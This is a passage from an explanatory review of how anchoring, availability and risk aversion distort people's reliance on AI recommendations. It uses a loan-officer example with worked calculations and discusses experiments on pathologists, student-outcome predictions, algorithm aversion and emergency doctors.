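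A weight of 0.5 is too low with the accurate AI, whose figure the officer would do better to copy, and too high with the inaccurate AI, whose figure she would do better to ignore. Someone who observed only the 0.5 could not tell whether she was anchored on the AI's figure, anchored on her own or weighting the two about right. The formula gives 0.5 only when person and adviser are equally accurate, though some researchers treat 0.5 as the rational benchmark for independent advice. Bias is easier to identify with the wheel of fortune, because its number deserves no weight and any pull towards it is therefore a bias.

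An officer's errors and an AI's are often not independent, since both will be misled if they rely on the same misleading accounts. If c is the covariance of their errors, the best weight becomes (v − c)/(v + u − 2c). With a correlation of 0.5, it rises from 0.8 to 1 for the accurate AI and falls from 0.2 to 0 for the inaccurate one, so in both cases the less accurate judgment should get no weight. A model trained on the officers' past decisions may well share their errors.

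### Pathologists who estimated every image twice

Rosbach and colleagues recruited 28 people who work with tissue samples, 25 of them pathologists. Just over half of the 28 had more than 15 years' experience. They estimated what percentage of the cells in an image were tumour cells, which laboratories need to know before running some genetic tests. Each participant assessed 20 images alone, then the same images two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. In both rounds, a ten-second countdown ran for half of the images. The AI was a working image-recognition model that was very accurate on about half of the images and made sizeable errors on the others.

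The average error of the estimates fell with the AI, from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with the countdown.

Rosbach and colleagues counted harmful changes of mind by treating an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum for direct DNA sequencing. In 38 of the 560 estimates made with the AI (7%), an expert who had been right alone moved to the wrong side with the AI. In another 29, an expert who had been wrong alone joined the AI on the right side. Harmful changes therefore slightly outnumbered helpful ones at this threshold, although estimates moved closer to the truth on average. The 7% is a share of all estimates, including those for which the AI was right, so the experts must have followed the AI in more than 7% of the cases where it was wrong.

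Correct judgments were lost 19 times with the countdown and 19 times without it. The final estimates in those cases were further from the truth under time pressure (27.8 points against 19.4), but the errors varied so much that the difference could easily be due to chance.

The main anchoring result comes from a regression that predicts each final estimate from the expert's first estimate and the AI's figure. The first estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's figure 0.44. The AI's weight was 0.41 without the countdown and 0.48 with it. Rosbach and colleagues interpret this as a moderate anchoring effect that time pressure strengthens.

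That reading is doubtful, because nobody estimated the images a second time without the AI. People who judge the same image two weeks apart give somewhat different answers. If a first estimate was far off, the second will probably be closer to the truth, and so closer to the AI's figure whenever the AI is roughly right. The regression counts this drift as the AI's influence. In the extreme case where the experts make completely new errors in the second round, are as accurate as the AI and see images that differ widely in their true percentages, the regression would give a weight of about 0.5 each to the first estimate and the AI's figure, even if the experts never saw the AI's figure. Real experts repeat some of their errors, so the true distortion is smaller, but it can't be measured from this experiment.

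The effect of the countdown may also reflect sensible weighting rather than bias. Experts working alone made errors about 13% larger when hurried, which corresponds to a variance about 27% higher. If the AI was as accurate as an unhurried expert, hurrying would raise the best weight on its figure from 0.50 to 0.56, a rise close to the observed 0.07.

Rosbach and colleagues also split the estimates by whether the AI's figure was closer to the truth than the expert's first estimate. Experts gave the AI's figure a weight of 0.74 when it was closer and 0.30 when it was further away. They therefore seem to have recognised much of the bad advice without being able to disregard it, though the split exaggerates how well they told good advice from bad. The AI's figure is most likely to be closer when the expert's first estimate was unusually poor, and such estimates would have improved on a second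 look anyway. A weight of 0.30 on worse advice is also not necessarily a mistake, because the experts could not know for certain which figure was closer, and an adviser with larger errors still deserves some weight if its errors are independent of the expert's.

People with more experience or confidence relied less on the AI, as one would expect of people who are right more often on their own. But experts who felt confident while using the AI relied on it more. The causation could run either way, since agreeing with the AI may have made them confident.

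### Following an AI that was supposedly 85% accurate

Rastogi and colleagues ran two experiments that researchers often cite as evidence of anchoring on AI. Participants, recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, used details such as study hours, absences and past failures to predict whether a student would pass a class. They first practised on 15 students and saw the right answer and the AI's prediction after each one. The team told them that the AI was 85% accurate and chose practice cases that matched this figure, but the AI was only 66.5% accurate on the full test set.

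In the first experiment, 47 people then judged 36 students with the AI's prediction on the screen. Rastogi and colleagues had reversed a correct prediction for eight of the students, which left the AI right in 58.3% of cases. Participants had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds per student and could not move on early. Each time limit applied to a block of nine students, and the limits came in random order. Participants overruled the reversed predictions 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. For the other students, they overruled the AI about 10% of the time, whatever the limit. Rastogi and colleagues concluded that people need time to adjust away from an anchor, but the confidence interval for the trend only just excluded zero.

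In the second experiment, which had 479 participants, Rastogi and colleagues trained the AI without three of the ten details that participants could see. The AI was correct about 60% of the time and people working alone were correct 61.9% of the time, but they were often right about different students, so a good combination could have been more accurate than either.

It did not. Four groups saw the AI's predictions under different time rules, and their accuracy ranged from 61% to 61.9%. One group had 25 seconds when the AI's confidence was low and 10 seconds when it was high. Another had the same limits and also saw whether the AI's confidence was "low" or "high". On students for whom the AI was wrong and had low confidence, people scored as follows:

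| Group | Correct when the AI was wrong with low confidence |
|---|---|
| No AI | 61.8% |
| Same time for every student | 36.4% |
| Time set at random | 36.2% |
| More time when the AI's confidence was low | 37.5% |
| The same, with the AI's confidence shown | 43.8% |

Extra time alone made almost no difference here, which fits poorly with the first experiment. Also showing people the AI's confidence, with the same time limits, raised the figure from 37.5% to 43.8%. Extra time without the confidence information may even have backfired. That group agreed with the AI less on the high-confidence cases (84%, against about 88% for the groups with equal or random time). Rastogi and colleagues suspect that long pauses on doubtful cases made the AI look worse than it was.

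Rastogi and colleagues see the drop from 61.8% to between 36% and 44% as harm done by anchoring. Jason Collins (2025) disagrees in *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?*, arguing that participants had good reason to follow the AI because they were told it was 85% accurate and then saw it perform that well in practice. They could have avoided losing accuracy on its wrong answers only by ignoring it completely. Following it also made them more accurate when it was right, so overall accuracy hardly changed.

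Rastogi and colleagues' own model offers a way to test this objection. It expresses evidence as odds and multiplies them:

odds after seeing the AI = (odds from the case)^α × (odds from the AI)^β × (prior odds)^γ.

Someone who weighs everything correctly has exponents of 1, and Rastogi and colleagues define anchoring as a β above 1. If an AI is right 85% of the time, the odds in favour of its prediction are 85 to 15, or about 5.7 to 1. At 60% accuracy they are only 1.5 to 1. Suppose a participant starts with even prior odds and judges from the student's details that the odds are 3 to 1 against the AI's prediction. If she believes the 85% claim, the combined odds favour the AI by 1.9 to 1 and she should follow it. If she knew its accuracy was 60%, they would favour her own answer by 2 to 1.

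Her β is 1 in both cases. But a researcher who judged her by the true accuracy would need a β above about 2.7 to explain why she followed the AI, because the student's details gave odds of 3 to 1 against the AI, and 1.5 to the power of 2.7 is roughly 3. He would wrongly diagnose severe anchoring, when her only mistake was believing what he told her.

Collins's objection therefore succeeds against the second experiment. It is weaker against the first, where the same people heard the same claim about accuracy but overruled more of the planted errors when they had more time. Belief in the claim cannot explain that difference by itself. However, participants learn less about a student in ten seconds than in 25, so they have better reason to rely on the AI when they have less time. Collins adds that pass/fail answers don't reveal whether a person starts from the AI's prediction and adjusts it,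 or accepts it unless she sees a clear reason not to. The experiments leave open whether participants gave the AI more weight than their beliefs justified.

An experiment could settle this by changing the number people see without changing what they know. Participants would give numerical estimates and receive honest information about the AI's accuracy. One group would see the AI's figure of, say, 300. Another would see 350, with a note that the computer had added 50 at random to the AI's figure. Both groups would have the same information, so people who update sensibly should give the same answers on average. If the second group's answers were higher, the larger number would have pulled them up, as the wheel did. A third group would answer twice without the AI, to measure the ordinary drift between first and second estimates. If the researchers also varied the AI's accuracy, they could compare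 the weights people used with the best weights, such as 0.8 and 0.2.

### Whether people move too little or too much

Collins suspects that if the AI really had been 85% accurate, the problem would have been people departing from its predictions too often. In support, he reanalysed data from an experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues (2018) in which people could use a statistical model's forecasts and sometimes alter them. When people could adjust each forecast by a limited amount, their changes barely affected accuracy. When they could change ten forecasts freely, they made them worse.

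*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides much broader evidence, pooling 370 results from 106 experiments. It reports differences in performance as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages in standard deviations. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). Where the AI was better alone, the combination did worse than the AI (g = −0.54). Where the person was better alone, the combination did better than the person (g = 0.46).

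Two tasks from one of these experiments illustrate the difference. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55%, the AI 73% and people with the AI 69%. When identifying birds, people alone scored 81%, the AI 73% and people with the AI 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

A simpler explanation that also fits is that people give advice roughly the same weight however good it is. Suppose the officer from the earlier table always uses a weight of 0.35. With the accurate AI, her error variance is 1.8, which is better than her own 4 but worse than the AI's 1. With the inaccurate AI, it is 3.65, slightly better than her own and far better than the AI's 16. This reproduces the pattern of losses with a better AI and gains with a worse one, even if she has no skill at telling good advice from bad. The calculation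 is only an illustration, since about 85% of the pooled results came from choices among fixed options rather than numerical estimates. Vaccaro and colleagues measured performance, so we can't tell from their data what weight people used.

A later analysis by the same researchers suggests that generative AI has not changed this pattern. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to search the literature and extract 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier review. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (g = −0.35). Only 171 results allowed the second comparison, and the experiments behind them may not be typical. The agents may also have misread papers, and the researchers checked only 30 by hand at each stage.

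On this evidence, people more often depart too far from a good AI's recommendations than stay too close to them. This fits Berger and colleagues' finding that people accept only about a third of correct advice that contradicts them. But many such experiments ask for the person's own answer first, and that answer can also act as an anchor. This order can't be the whole explanation, because in the hotel-review task people saw the AI's prediction along with the review and still did worse than the AI alone. Even so, an average taken mostly from laboratory choices is a poor guide to what happens when an officer edits a prefilled loan amount or a labeller corrects a suggested label.

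Reviewers can underuse advice overall and still anchor on particular recommendations. With a fixed weight of 0.35, the officer gives too little weight to the accurate AI and too much to the inaccurate one. When the inaccurate AI proposes a loan 100,000 yuan above her own figure, she raises her figure by 35,000, although the best adjustment would be 20,000.

### First impressions of the system

A reviewer can also anchor on her first impression of the whole system, rather than on a number or prediction for a single case. In *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance* (2021), Nourani, Roy and colleagues varied whether users first saw the strengths or the weaknesses of an explainable AI system, one that shows people reasons for its outputs. According to the survey *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), users who saw the strengths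 first relied on the system more and made significantly more errors. Those who saw the weaknesses first relied more on themselves and made fewer errors, but they underestimated what the system could do.

An early failure therefore made people more careful and also gave them a less accurate picture of the system. The extra care is more useful if the system often goes wrong later. With a highly accurate AI, people who rely on their own judgment after a bad start would reject many sound recommendations.

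In their labelling experiment, Beck and colleagues found no reliable effect of early errors, but they varied only the first three figures. The effect Nourani and colleagues found may occur only after a longer introduction to the system, or after one in which the system's weaknesses form a recognisable pattern. Two experiments on different tasks aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

Reviewers are sometimes right to be influenced by what they see first. Suppose a reviewer starts with no opinion of an AI and treats this as equivalent to having seen one right answer and one wrong answer. If the AI's first five recommendations are correct, a standard statistical rule puts its accuracy at 6/7, or 86%. If the first five are all wrong, the same rule gives 1/7, or 14%. Two reviewers with these histories should treat the sixth recommendation very differently. But if the first reviewer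 then sees five errors and the second sees five correct answers, both should arrive at 6/12, or 50%. Any remaining gap between their estimates is a bias, provided that the cases were equally informative and the AI has not changed.

That last condition often fails because developers replace their models. Reviewers then have good reason to discount what they saw of the old model. A loan officer who is still anchored on the old model's early mistakes will reject too many of the new model's recommendations, and her rejections will be recorded as judgments of the new model.

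## Availability: judging an AI by the errors that come to mind

Few reviewers have a record of an AI's past errors that they can consult. A loan officer who wonders how often the AI goes wrong has to think back over its recommendations, and the cases she remembers may not be typical. In *Availability*, Tversky and Kahneman (1973) described the mental shortcut of relying on what comes to mind easily, which they called the availability heuristic.

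The shortcut usually works, because common things are easier to recall than rare ones. It fails when something other than frequency makes examples easy to recall. Tversky and Kahneman played people recorded lists of 39 names, each with 19 very famous people of one sex and 20 less famous people of the other. Listeners who tried to write the names down recalled 12.3 of the famous names on average and 8.4 of the less famous ones. Another 99 listeners judged whether their list had more men or more women, and 80 of them wrongly chose the sex with the famous names.

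A loan officer remembers a default that followed months of phone calls with the borrower more easily than any one loan that was repaid on time.

The officer can also misjudge which kinds of case the AI gets wrong. Tversky and Kahneman described a clinician who recalls that nearly all his patients who attempted suicide were severely depressed, and concludes that his current depressed patient is likely to attempt it too. He has forgotten the majority of depressed patients, who never attempted it. The officer makes the same mistake if she starts rejecting the restaurant loans the AI recommends because its two worst recommendations were for restaurants, without thinking of the restaurants that repaid. People can hold such beliefs despite contrary evidence. In experiments by Chapman and Chapman that Tversky and Kahneman cite, people saw the links they expected between symptoms and patients' drawings,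 even when the true correlation was negative.

Availability can also make people too confident. Tversky and Kahneman quote the geographer Robert Kates, who found that managers on flood plains treated recent floods as an upper limit on the losses they needed to worry about.

Tversky and Kahneman noted that people judge relative frequencies quite accurately over long series of trials, where they seem to infer a general rate instead of recalling examples. A reviewer who handles hundreds of similar recommendations a week may therefore be less prone to availability bias than one who sees a few a month.

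### A reviewer who gives recent cases extra weight

A simple model illustrates how memory could distort approvals in both directions. Suppose a reviewer keeps a running estimate of the AI's failure rate and updates it after every case:

new estimate = 0.9 × old estimate + 0.1 × latest case,

where the latest case counts as 1 if the AI was wrong and 0 if it was right. The weight of 0.1 is invented for the illustration. If the true failure rate is 5% and her estimate starts there, one failure raises it to 14.5%. Twenty clean cases then lower it to about 1.8%. The AI has not changed.

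Let her approval threshold be 0.9, which is right for a lender that loses nine times as much on a bad loan as it earns on a good one. Some applications are ordinary. Others contain a warning sign that triples the odds that the AI's recommendation to grant is wrong. Her estimates of the chance that the recommendation is correct are as follows:

| Her estimate of the failure rate | Ordinary application | Application with a warning sign |
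|---|---|---|
| 5% (the true rate) | 95%: approve | 86%: reject |
| 14.5% (just after a failure) | 86%: reject | 66%: reject |
| 1.8% (after twenty clean cases) | 98%: approve | 95%: approve |

Just after the failure, she wrongly rejects recommendations on ordinary applications, and after the quiet spell she wrongly approves those on applications with a warning sign.

Four clean cases would bring her estimate back below 10%, and she would approve ordinary applications again. But because of selective labels, she learns nothing from the loans she refuses. If she refuses all of them, she sees no clean cases and her estimate stays at 14.5%. It falls only if she hears about her colleagues' loans or if some applications are strong enough for her to approve anyway.

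Over a long series in which she learns every outcome, her estimates average the true 5%, but they are too low about 60% of the time and briefly much too high after each failure. A manager who looked only at her average estimate for the year could miss both mistakes.

Giving recent cases extra weight is sometimes sensible. If the AI or the economy keeps changing, a weight of 0.1 for the latest case might be about right. If the AI's failure rate never changes, all cases should count equally, so the hundredth case should have a weight of 0.01, and a failure should raise the estimate from 5% to about 6%. The model accounts only for how recent a case is, but a dramatic failure can stay in memory longer than a dull one of the same age. Giving the dramatic failure a weight of 0.3 would raise the estimate from 5% to 33.5%.

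### Little direct evidence

A direct test of availability would give two groups of reviewers the same AI with the same number of errors, vary only how memorable the errors were, and compare how many later recommendations each group approved. None of the studies discussed below did this. Kliegr, Bahník and Fürnkranz (2018), in *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases*, covered twenty biases that might affect how people interpret machine-learned rules. They took their evidence from general psychology and called for experiments on machine learning itself. Seven years later, von Felten and colleagues wrote that experiments on how cognitive biases interact with AI were still scarce.

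The indirect evidence is more plentiful. Some comes from studies of people who watched an algorithm make mistakes, and some from studies without AI, of doctors and of people searching for rare objects.

### Giving up on an algorithm after seeing it err

In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey report five experiments on how people react to an algorithm's errors. In the first, 361 people used details such as test scores and work experience to predict how well MBA students had done relative to their classmates. A statistical model did the same. One group first saw the model's predictions for 15 students along with the true results. Another made its own predictions and saw the results, a third did both, and a fourth skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for the model's predictions or their own on ten more students, at $1 for each prediction within five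 percentiles of the truth.

People who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it, although it would have earned them more on average. The same happened when the choice was between the model and another person, and in a task on airline passenger numbers, where people's own errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. Across the five experiments, 83% of participants who saw both the model's results and a person's had seen the model do better. Dietvorst and colleagues concluded that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake.

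Participants' estimates in the first experiment show that part of the change was reasonable learning. The last row of the table follows from the average bonuses each method would have earned.

| | Model within five percentiles | Own prediction within five percentiles |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate by people who had seen neither | 47% | 37% |
| Estimate by people who had seen only the model | 28% | 33% |
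| Estimate by people who had seen both | 37% | 32% |
| Actual result | about 18% | about 14% |

People at first greatly overestimated the model's performance, and seeing its errors made their estimates more accurate. They also greatly overestimated their own performance, and their estimates of themselves improved less. Those who had seen only the model perform thought on average that they would beat it, so betting on themselves was consistent with their beliefs.

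Learning explains the other results less well. People who had seen both the model's results and their own expected the model to do better, yet most still bet on themselves. In a later experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues with 1,036 people, some participants expected the model to make more perfect predictions than they would. Of these, 63% of those who had not seen its results chose it, compared with 55% of those who had. In the first experiment, participants stated their beliefs only after choosing, so some may have adjusted them to fit the choice.

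Availability could contribute to algorithm aversion if a machine's mistake is more surprising than a person's and so easier to recall. But Dietvorst and colleagues did not measure which errors people remembered, and participants made their choice soon after seeing the results. They also made a single choice for all the remaining predictions, whereas a reviewer can accept some recommendations and change others. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, a follow-up by the same researchers, found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly, so the aversion may be weaker among reviewers.

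*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reports six experiments in which people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person, which suggests that people are not averse to algorithms in general. This is compatible with Dietvorst and colleagues' findings, because participants in their experiments who had not seen the model's results were also more confident in it than in human forecasts.

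### Errors by generative AI

In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested how people react to errors by an AI tool that draws diagrams from written instructions. Their 577 participants watched it attempt ten diagrams and fail on one, three or five. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, which would earn them $0.50 for each success. The computer drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least as much paid that price and used the tool. Under these rules, participants did best by bidding what using the tool was worth to them.

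Average bids were $0.27 after one error, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. If participants had expected the tool to keep failing at the same rate, the chance they were bidding on would have been worth $0.45, $0.35 and $0.25. From one error to five, bids fell by 6 cents while this value fell by 20 cents. By this measure, people reacted too little to the extra errors. The comparison is rough, because participants had to write their own instructions for the new diagrams and may have expected a different success rate from the one they had watched.

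Anthis and colleagues expected the more surprising failures, those on easy diagrams, to put people off more than failures on hard ones. Average bids were $0.23 after failures on easy diagrams and $0.25 after failures on hard ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This is only weak evidence against an availability effect, because participants did not need to rely on memory. Before they bid, they saw a summary of the tool's performance that included the percentage of errors.

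### An AI that kept suggesting dengue

The pattern of an AI's errors can matter even when their number stays the same. Von Felten and colleagues asked 46 people to diagnose 120 fictional patients as having a cold, flu or dengue fever, first alone and then with an AI's suggestion. For half of the patients, the suggestion came from a model trained on equal numbers of cases of each disease. For the other half, it came from a model that suggested dengue too often because it was trained mostly on dengue cases, a problem called class imbalance. The researchers chose the cases so that each model was right exactly half the time.

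When the AI was right and participants' first answer was wrong, they switched to the AI's answer 55% of the time with the balanced model and only 12% with the unbalanced one. When the AI was wrong and their first answer was right, they kept their answer 58% of the time with the balanced model and 75% with the unbalanced one. Von Felten and colleagues suggest that people noticed the unbalanced model's systematic errors and stopped relying on it, even when it was right.

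Participants may instead have been relying on the instructions, which described dengue as very rare, with only six locally acquired cases in Europe. Rejecting a dengue suggestion for that reason was sensible, but the experiment counted it as relying too little on the AI whenever the fictional patient had dengue.

The unbalanced model also seems to have changed how people answered before they saw its advice. As the experiment went on, participants chose dengue more often in these first answers when working with the unbalanced model, and less often when working with the balanced one. Von Felten and colleagues interpret this as the AI's bias strengthening base-rate neglect, the tendency to give too little weight to how common something is in general. Availability would predict the same result, because repeated suggestions of dengue bring the disease to mind. Ordinary learning would too, since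 dengue was far more common among these fictional patients than in Europe. Von Felten and colleagues added the analysis of change over time after registering their study plan, so the finding needs to be replicated. If the drift is real, an AI can influence a reviewer's first answer even when she gives it before seeing the recommendation.

### Doctors after a memorable case

Medicine provides better evidence that a recent case can change later decisions. *Influence of the Availability Heuristic on Physicians in the Emergency Department* (Ly, 2021) used records from US Veterans Affairs hospitals to study testing for pulmonary embolism, a dangerous blood clot in the lung. The records covered 7,370 emergency doctors and 416,720 visits for shortness of breath, and doctors tested for a clot in 9% of visits on average (HealthDay, 2021). In the ten days after one of their patients was diagnosed with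 a clot, doctors' testing rate rose by about 1.4 percentage points. Ly found no significant change over the following 50 days.

According to First10EM's *Empirical evidence of the availability bias in emergency medicine*, Ly compared each doctor's testing with that same doctor's testing in the 60 days before the diagnosis, so the result doesn't simply reflect differences between cautious and relaxed doctors. Ly also adjusted for risk factors such as cancer and recent surgery. The quick return to normal testing fits availability better than learning, since one would expect a useful lesson about the signs of a clot to last longer than ten days. The extra tests weren't necessarily mistakes, because the usual rate may have been too low.

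Some family doctors describe this influence themselves. In interviews reported in *I Can't Find Anything Wrong*, they said one reason they suspected a clot was having missed one before. However, availability may not be the most common bias in medical decisions. One study covered by the review *Cognitive biases in clinical decision-making in prehospital critical care* found it the least common of four biases, which included anchoring.

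In a laboratory experiment, researchers can tell whether a recent case leads to wrong answers because they know the right ones. Sílvia Mamede and colleagues published such an experiment in 2010, with 36 trainee doctors in Rotterdam. The trainees first evaluated a set of diagnoses and then diagnosed new patients, some of whom had symptoms like those in the earlier cases but different diseases. Second-year trainees were less accurate on these lookalike cases than on the others, but first-year trainees were not. The trainees' answers improved when they went back over the symptoms systematically. This is fairly direct evidence of availability in diagnosis, but the trainees were not judging an AI.

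A lender could make Ly's comparison with its own records by checking whether an officer rejects more of the AI's recommendations in the days after a loan she approved defaults. It would also need her colleagues' decisions from the same days. If her colleagues also became stricter, a change in the AI or the economy would be a better explanation than her memory of the default.

### When errors are rare

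If an AI is wrong in 1% of cases, a reviewer who has seen 50 of its recommendations has a 61% chance of having seen no errors. She may conclude that it never fails, even if she remembers every recommendation perfectly.

Ralph Hertwig, Greg Barron, Elke Weber and Ido Erev studied this problem in 2004 with gambles. Some participants read the probability of each outcome, while others learned about the gambles by drawing sample outcomes for as long as they liked. Those who sampled tended to choose as if rare outcomes were less likely than they were. Many drew so few outcomes that they saw the rare one less often than its probability implied, or never saw it. They also gave more weight to their later draws, much like the reviewer in the model above. A small sample can thus produce the same overconfidence as availability even when memory is accurate, while giving extra weight to recent cases is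 closer to what Tversky and Kahneman described.

Rarity also makes errors harder to catch. In a 2005 experiment, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had people search for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. Someone who searches an AI's recommendations for mistakes has a similar task, and may also check less because the AI is usually right.

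However, a rise in missed errors can be the right response to their rarity. Signal detection theory gives the best cut-off for a reviewer with an ability (d′) of 2 when a wrong approval costs four times as much as a right one gains:

| Share of recommendations that are wrong | Share of the wrong ones that the best cut-off lets through |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5% |
| 10% | 28% |
| 1% | 73% |

When errors are rare, a strict reviewer rejects many correct recommendations for every mistake she catches, so being more lenient gives better results. Even an unbiased reviewer would approve nearly three-quarters of the wrong recommendations in the last row.

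The stakes can reverse this conclusion. If a wrong approval does 99 times as much harm as a right one does good, as it might when a suitcase contains a weapon, the best cut-off in the last row is neutral and lets through only 16% of the errors. A reviewer with the same ability who missed 30% would then be too lenient, whether because she forgot what the errors looked like or stopped searching too soon.

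## Risk aversion: avoiding the error that would be blamed

A reviewer can check the evidence properly and still reject a recommendation she should accept, because she fears one kind of mistake more than the other. People usually call this risk aversion, but the term covers four motives: dislike of variable outcomes, loss aversion, dislike of unknown odds, and avoidance of blame. Any of them can lead a loan officer to refuse the same loan, but they differ in what would change her mind and in whether her caution serves the lender.

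### Four reasons to refuse the same loan

Suppose again that the AI recommends granting a loan that earns 1 unit if the borrower repays and loses 4 if he defaults. The loan is worth approving if the chance of repayment is above 80%, and at 85% it gains 0.25 units on average.

Economists usually use "risk aversion" to mean a dislike of variable outcomes. A risk-averse person would rather have 0.25 units for certain than make the loan, and if she is risk-averse enough, she would turn the loan down even for nothing in return. The sensible amount of risk aversion depends on how badly a loss would hurt. In a common model, the value of money rises with its logarithm, so each extra unit is worth less than the one before. A lender with only 10 units of capital should then require an 84% chance of repayment, because a default would wipe out four-tenths of its money. A lender with 10,000 units should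 require 80%, the same as if it cared only about the average outcome. Gains and losses largely cancel out over thousands of loans, unless many borrowers default together, as in a recession. A large bank therefore has little reason to want its officers to be risk-averse about single loans.

Loss aversion means weighing a loss more heavily than a gain of the same size. Bizer, Filiz and colleagues (2024), in *Casting out the devil with Beelzebub?*, cite a meta-analysis of 607 estimates that put the average weight on losses at 1.8 to 2.1 times the weight on gains. With λ as this weight, the threshold becomes

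λL / (λL + G).

If λ is 2, the felt loss doubles from 4 units to 8, and the threshold rises from 0.80 to 0.89. At an 85% chance of repayment, the loan feels like an average loss of 0.35 units (0.85 − 0.15 × 8), although it actually gains 0.25 on average. The officer rejects every recommendation to grant a loan whose chance of repayment is between the two thresholds, and each rejection costs the lender up to 0.44 units on average. The bank's size doesn't change this as long as she judges one loan at a time.

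Daniel Ellsberg described the dislike of unknown odds in 1961, and economists now call it ambiguity aversion. Many people would rather bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than on one with an unknown mix, whichever colour they have to bet on. A loan officer may feel the same about a newly installed model. Suppose she thinks its recommendation has a 75% to 95% chance of being correct, and her best estimate is 85%. If she acts on the lowest figure, she will reject the recommendation, although she would accept it if she knew the chance was 85%. The lender's average gain from accepting is the same in both cases. The lender may even have reason to accept more of the new model's recommendations, because it would learn from the repayments and defaults how accurate the model is.

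An officer can want to avoid blame without having any unusual attitude to money or chance. She may be reprimanded if a loan she approved defaults, but nobody will find out that a borrower she refused would have repaid. If the reprimand is as bad for her as 4 more units of loss, she too will lend only when the chance of repayment is above 89%. She has weighed the consequences for herself correctly, but the lender forgoes 0.25 units on average each time she refuses a loan with an 85% chance of repayment.

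However, if the true cost of a default is 8 units, the correct threshold is 89%, and an officer who refuses at 85% is not biased.

The officer's threshold alone doesn't show which explanation is correct. An officer who underestimates borrowers, taking an 85% chance of repayment for 78%, would refuse many of the same loans. The manager could learn more by changing one thing at a time. If the officer becomes more lenient on the same loans when a committee shares responsibility for her decisions, she was probably avoiding blame.

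### When the recommendation becomes the reference point

An officer who lends only when the chance of repayment is above 89% will also wrongly approve a recommendation to deny a loan when that chance is 85%. Her caution in this example doesn't depend on what the AI recommends. In *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) model a person who is more cautious when the AI recommends caution. She chooses between a safe action, such as refusing a loan or jailing a defendant, and a risky one, such as lending or releasing. If she departs from the recommendation and is wrong, she feels worse than if she had made the same error by following it. McLaughlin and Spiess suggest this may be because an institution audits or criticises people who overrule the algorithm, or because people treat the recommended action as a reference point and feel any worse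 result as a loss.

Let r be the chance of repayment, D the extra cost of lending against advice to a borrower who defaults, and E the extra cost of refusing against advice a borrower who would have repaid. In the notation of the loan example, the officer lends when

r > (L + D) / (L + D + G) if the AI recommends denial,

r > L / (L + G + E) if the AI recommends granting.

With G = 1 and L = 4, the thresholds are as follows:

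| The AI recommends | Extra felt cost | The officer lends if r is above |
|---|---|---|
| Either, with no reference effect | 0 | 0.80 |
| Denial | D = 4 | 0.89 |
| Granting | E = 1 | 0.67 |
| Granting | E = 4 | 0.44 |

An officer with D = 4 accepts a denial at r = 0.85. If E = 1, she accepts a recommendation to grant at r = 0.70, where the lender loses 0.5 units on average. Both times she is avoiding the mistake that would feel worse, though an observer might call her timid in the first case and reckless in the second. In lending, D is probably larger than E, because the lender sees defaults but not which refused borrowers would have repaid.

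A recommendation also carries information, which should change the officer's estimate of r. McLaughlin and Spiess separate this useful effect from the shift in her threshold with a simple example. The officer and the AI each see their own risk signal, a number between 0 and 1. All values are equally likely, the two signals are independent, and the borrower defaults if they add up to 1 or more. The AI recommends denial whenever its own signal is above 0.5. With the same costs of 1 and 4, the average loss per application works out as follows (here a wrongly refused loan counts as a loss of 1, so lower is better):

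| Officer | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Has no AI | 0.400 |
| Has the AI and feels no extra cost | 0.200 |
| Has the AI and feels an extra cost of D = 4 | 0.205 |
| Always follows the AI | 0.625 |

The extra penalty of 4 does little harm here, because an officer rarely lends after a recommendation to deny anyway. She overrules the recommendation when her own signal is below 0.10, and the penalty lowers that threshold to 0.06. But if she is so afraid of contradicting the AI that she always follows it, she does worse than she would with no AI, because her decision no longer uses what she knows about the borrower.

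McLaughlin and Spiess prove that a larger D or E can never reduce the average loss, and that in some settings any recommendation is worse than none. They suggest that an algorithm should less often recommend the option that people are afraid to overrule, and should give no recommendation when it is unsure. Their argument is theoretical, so evidence from courts, universities and banks is needed to tell whether reviewers really feel these penalties.

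### Bail judges and the cover of a lenient recommendation

A risk score might change how people weigh risk even without a recommendation. Green and Chen (2021) tested this in a laboratory experiment. According to McLaughlin and Spiess, the experiment suggests that risk scores can make people too sensitive to perceived risk and less attentive to other things that matter to the decision. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, add that this shift can work against a policy's goals even when people's predictions become more accurate.

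In the loan example, the AI's risk score can make the officer's estimate more accurate and also make her more averse to risk. Suppose that, working alone, she estimates a borrower's chance of repayment at 82%, when it is really 85%, and makes the loan. With the score she gets the figure exactly right, but seeing the risk of default leads her to count the loss double, so she refuses a loan she should have made.

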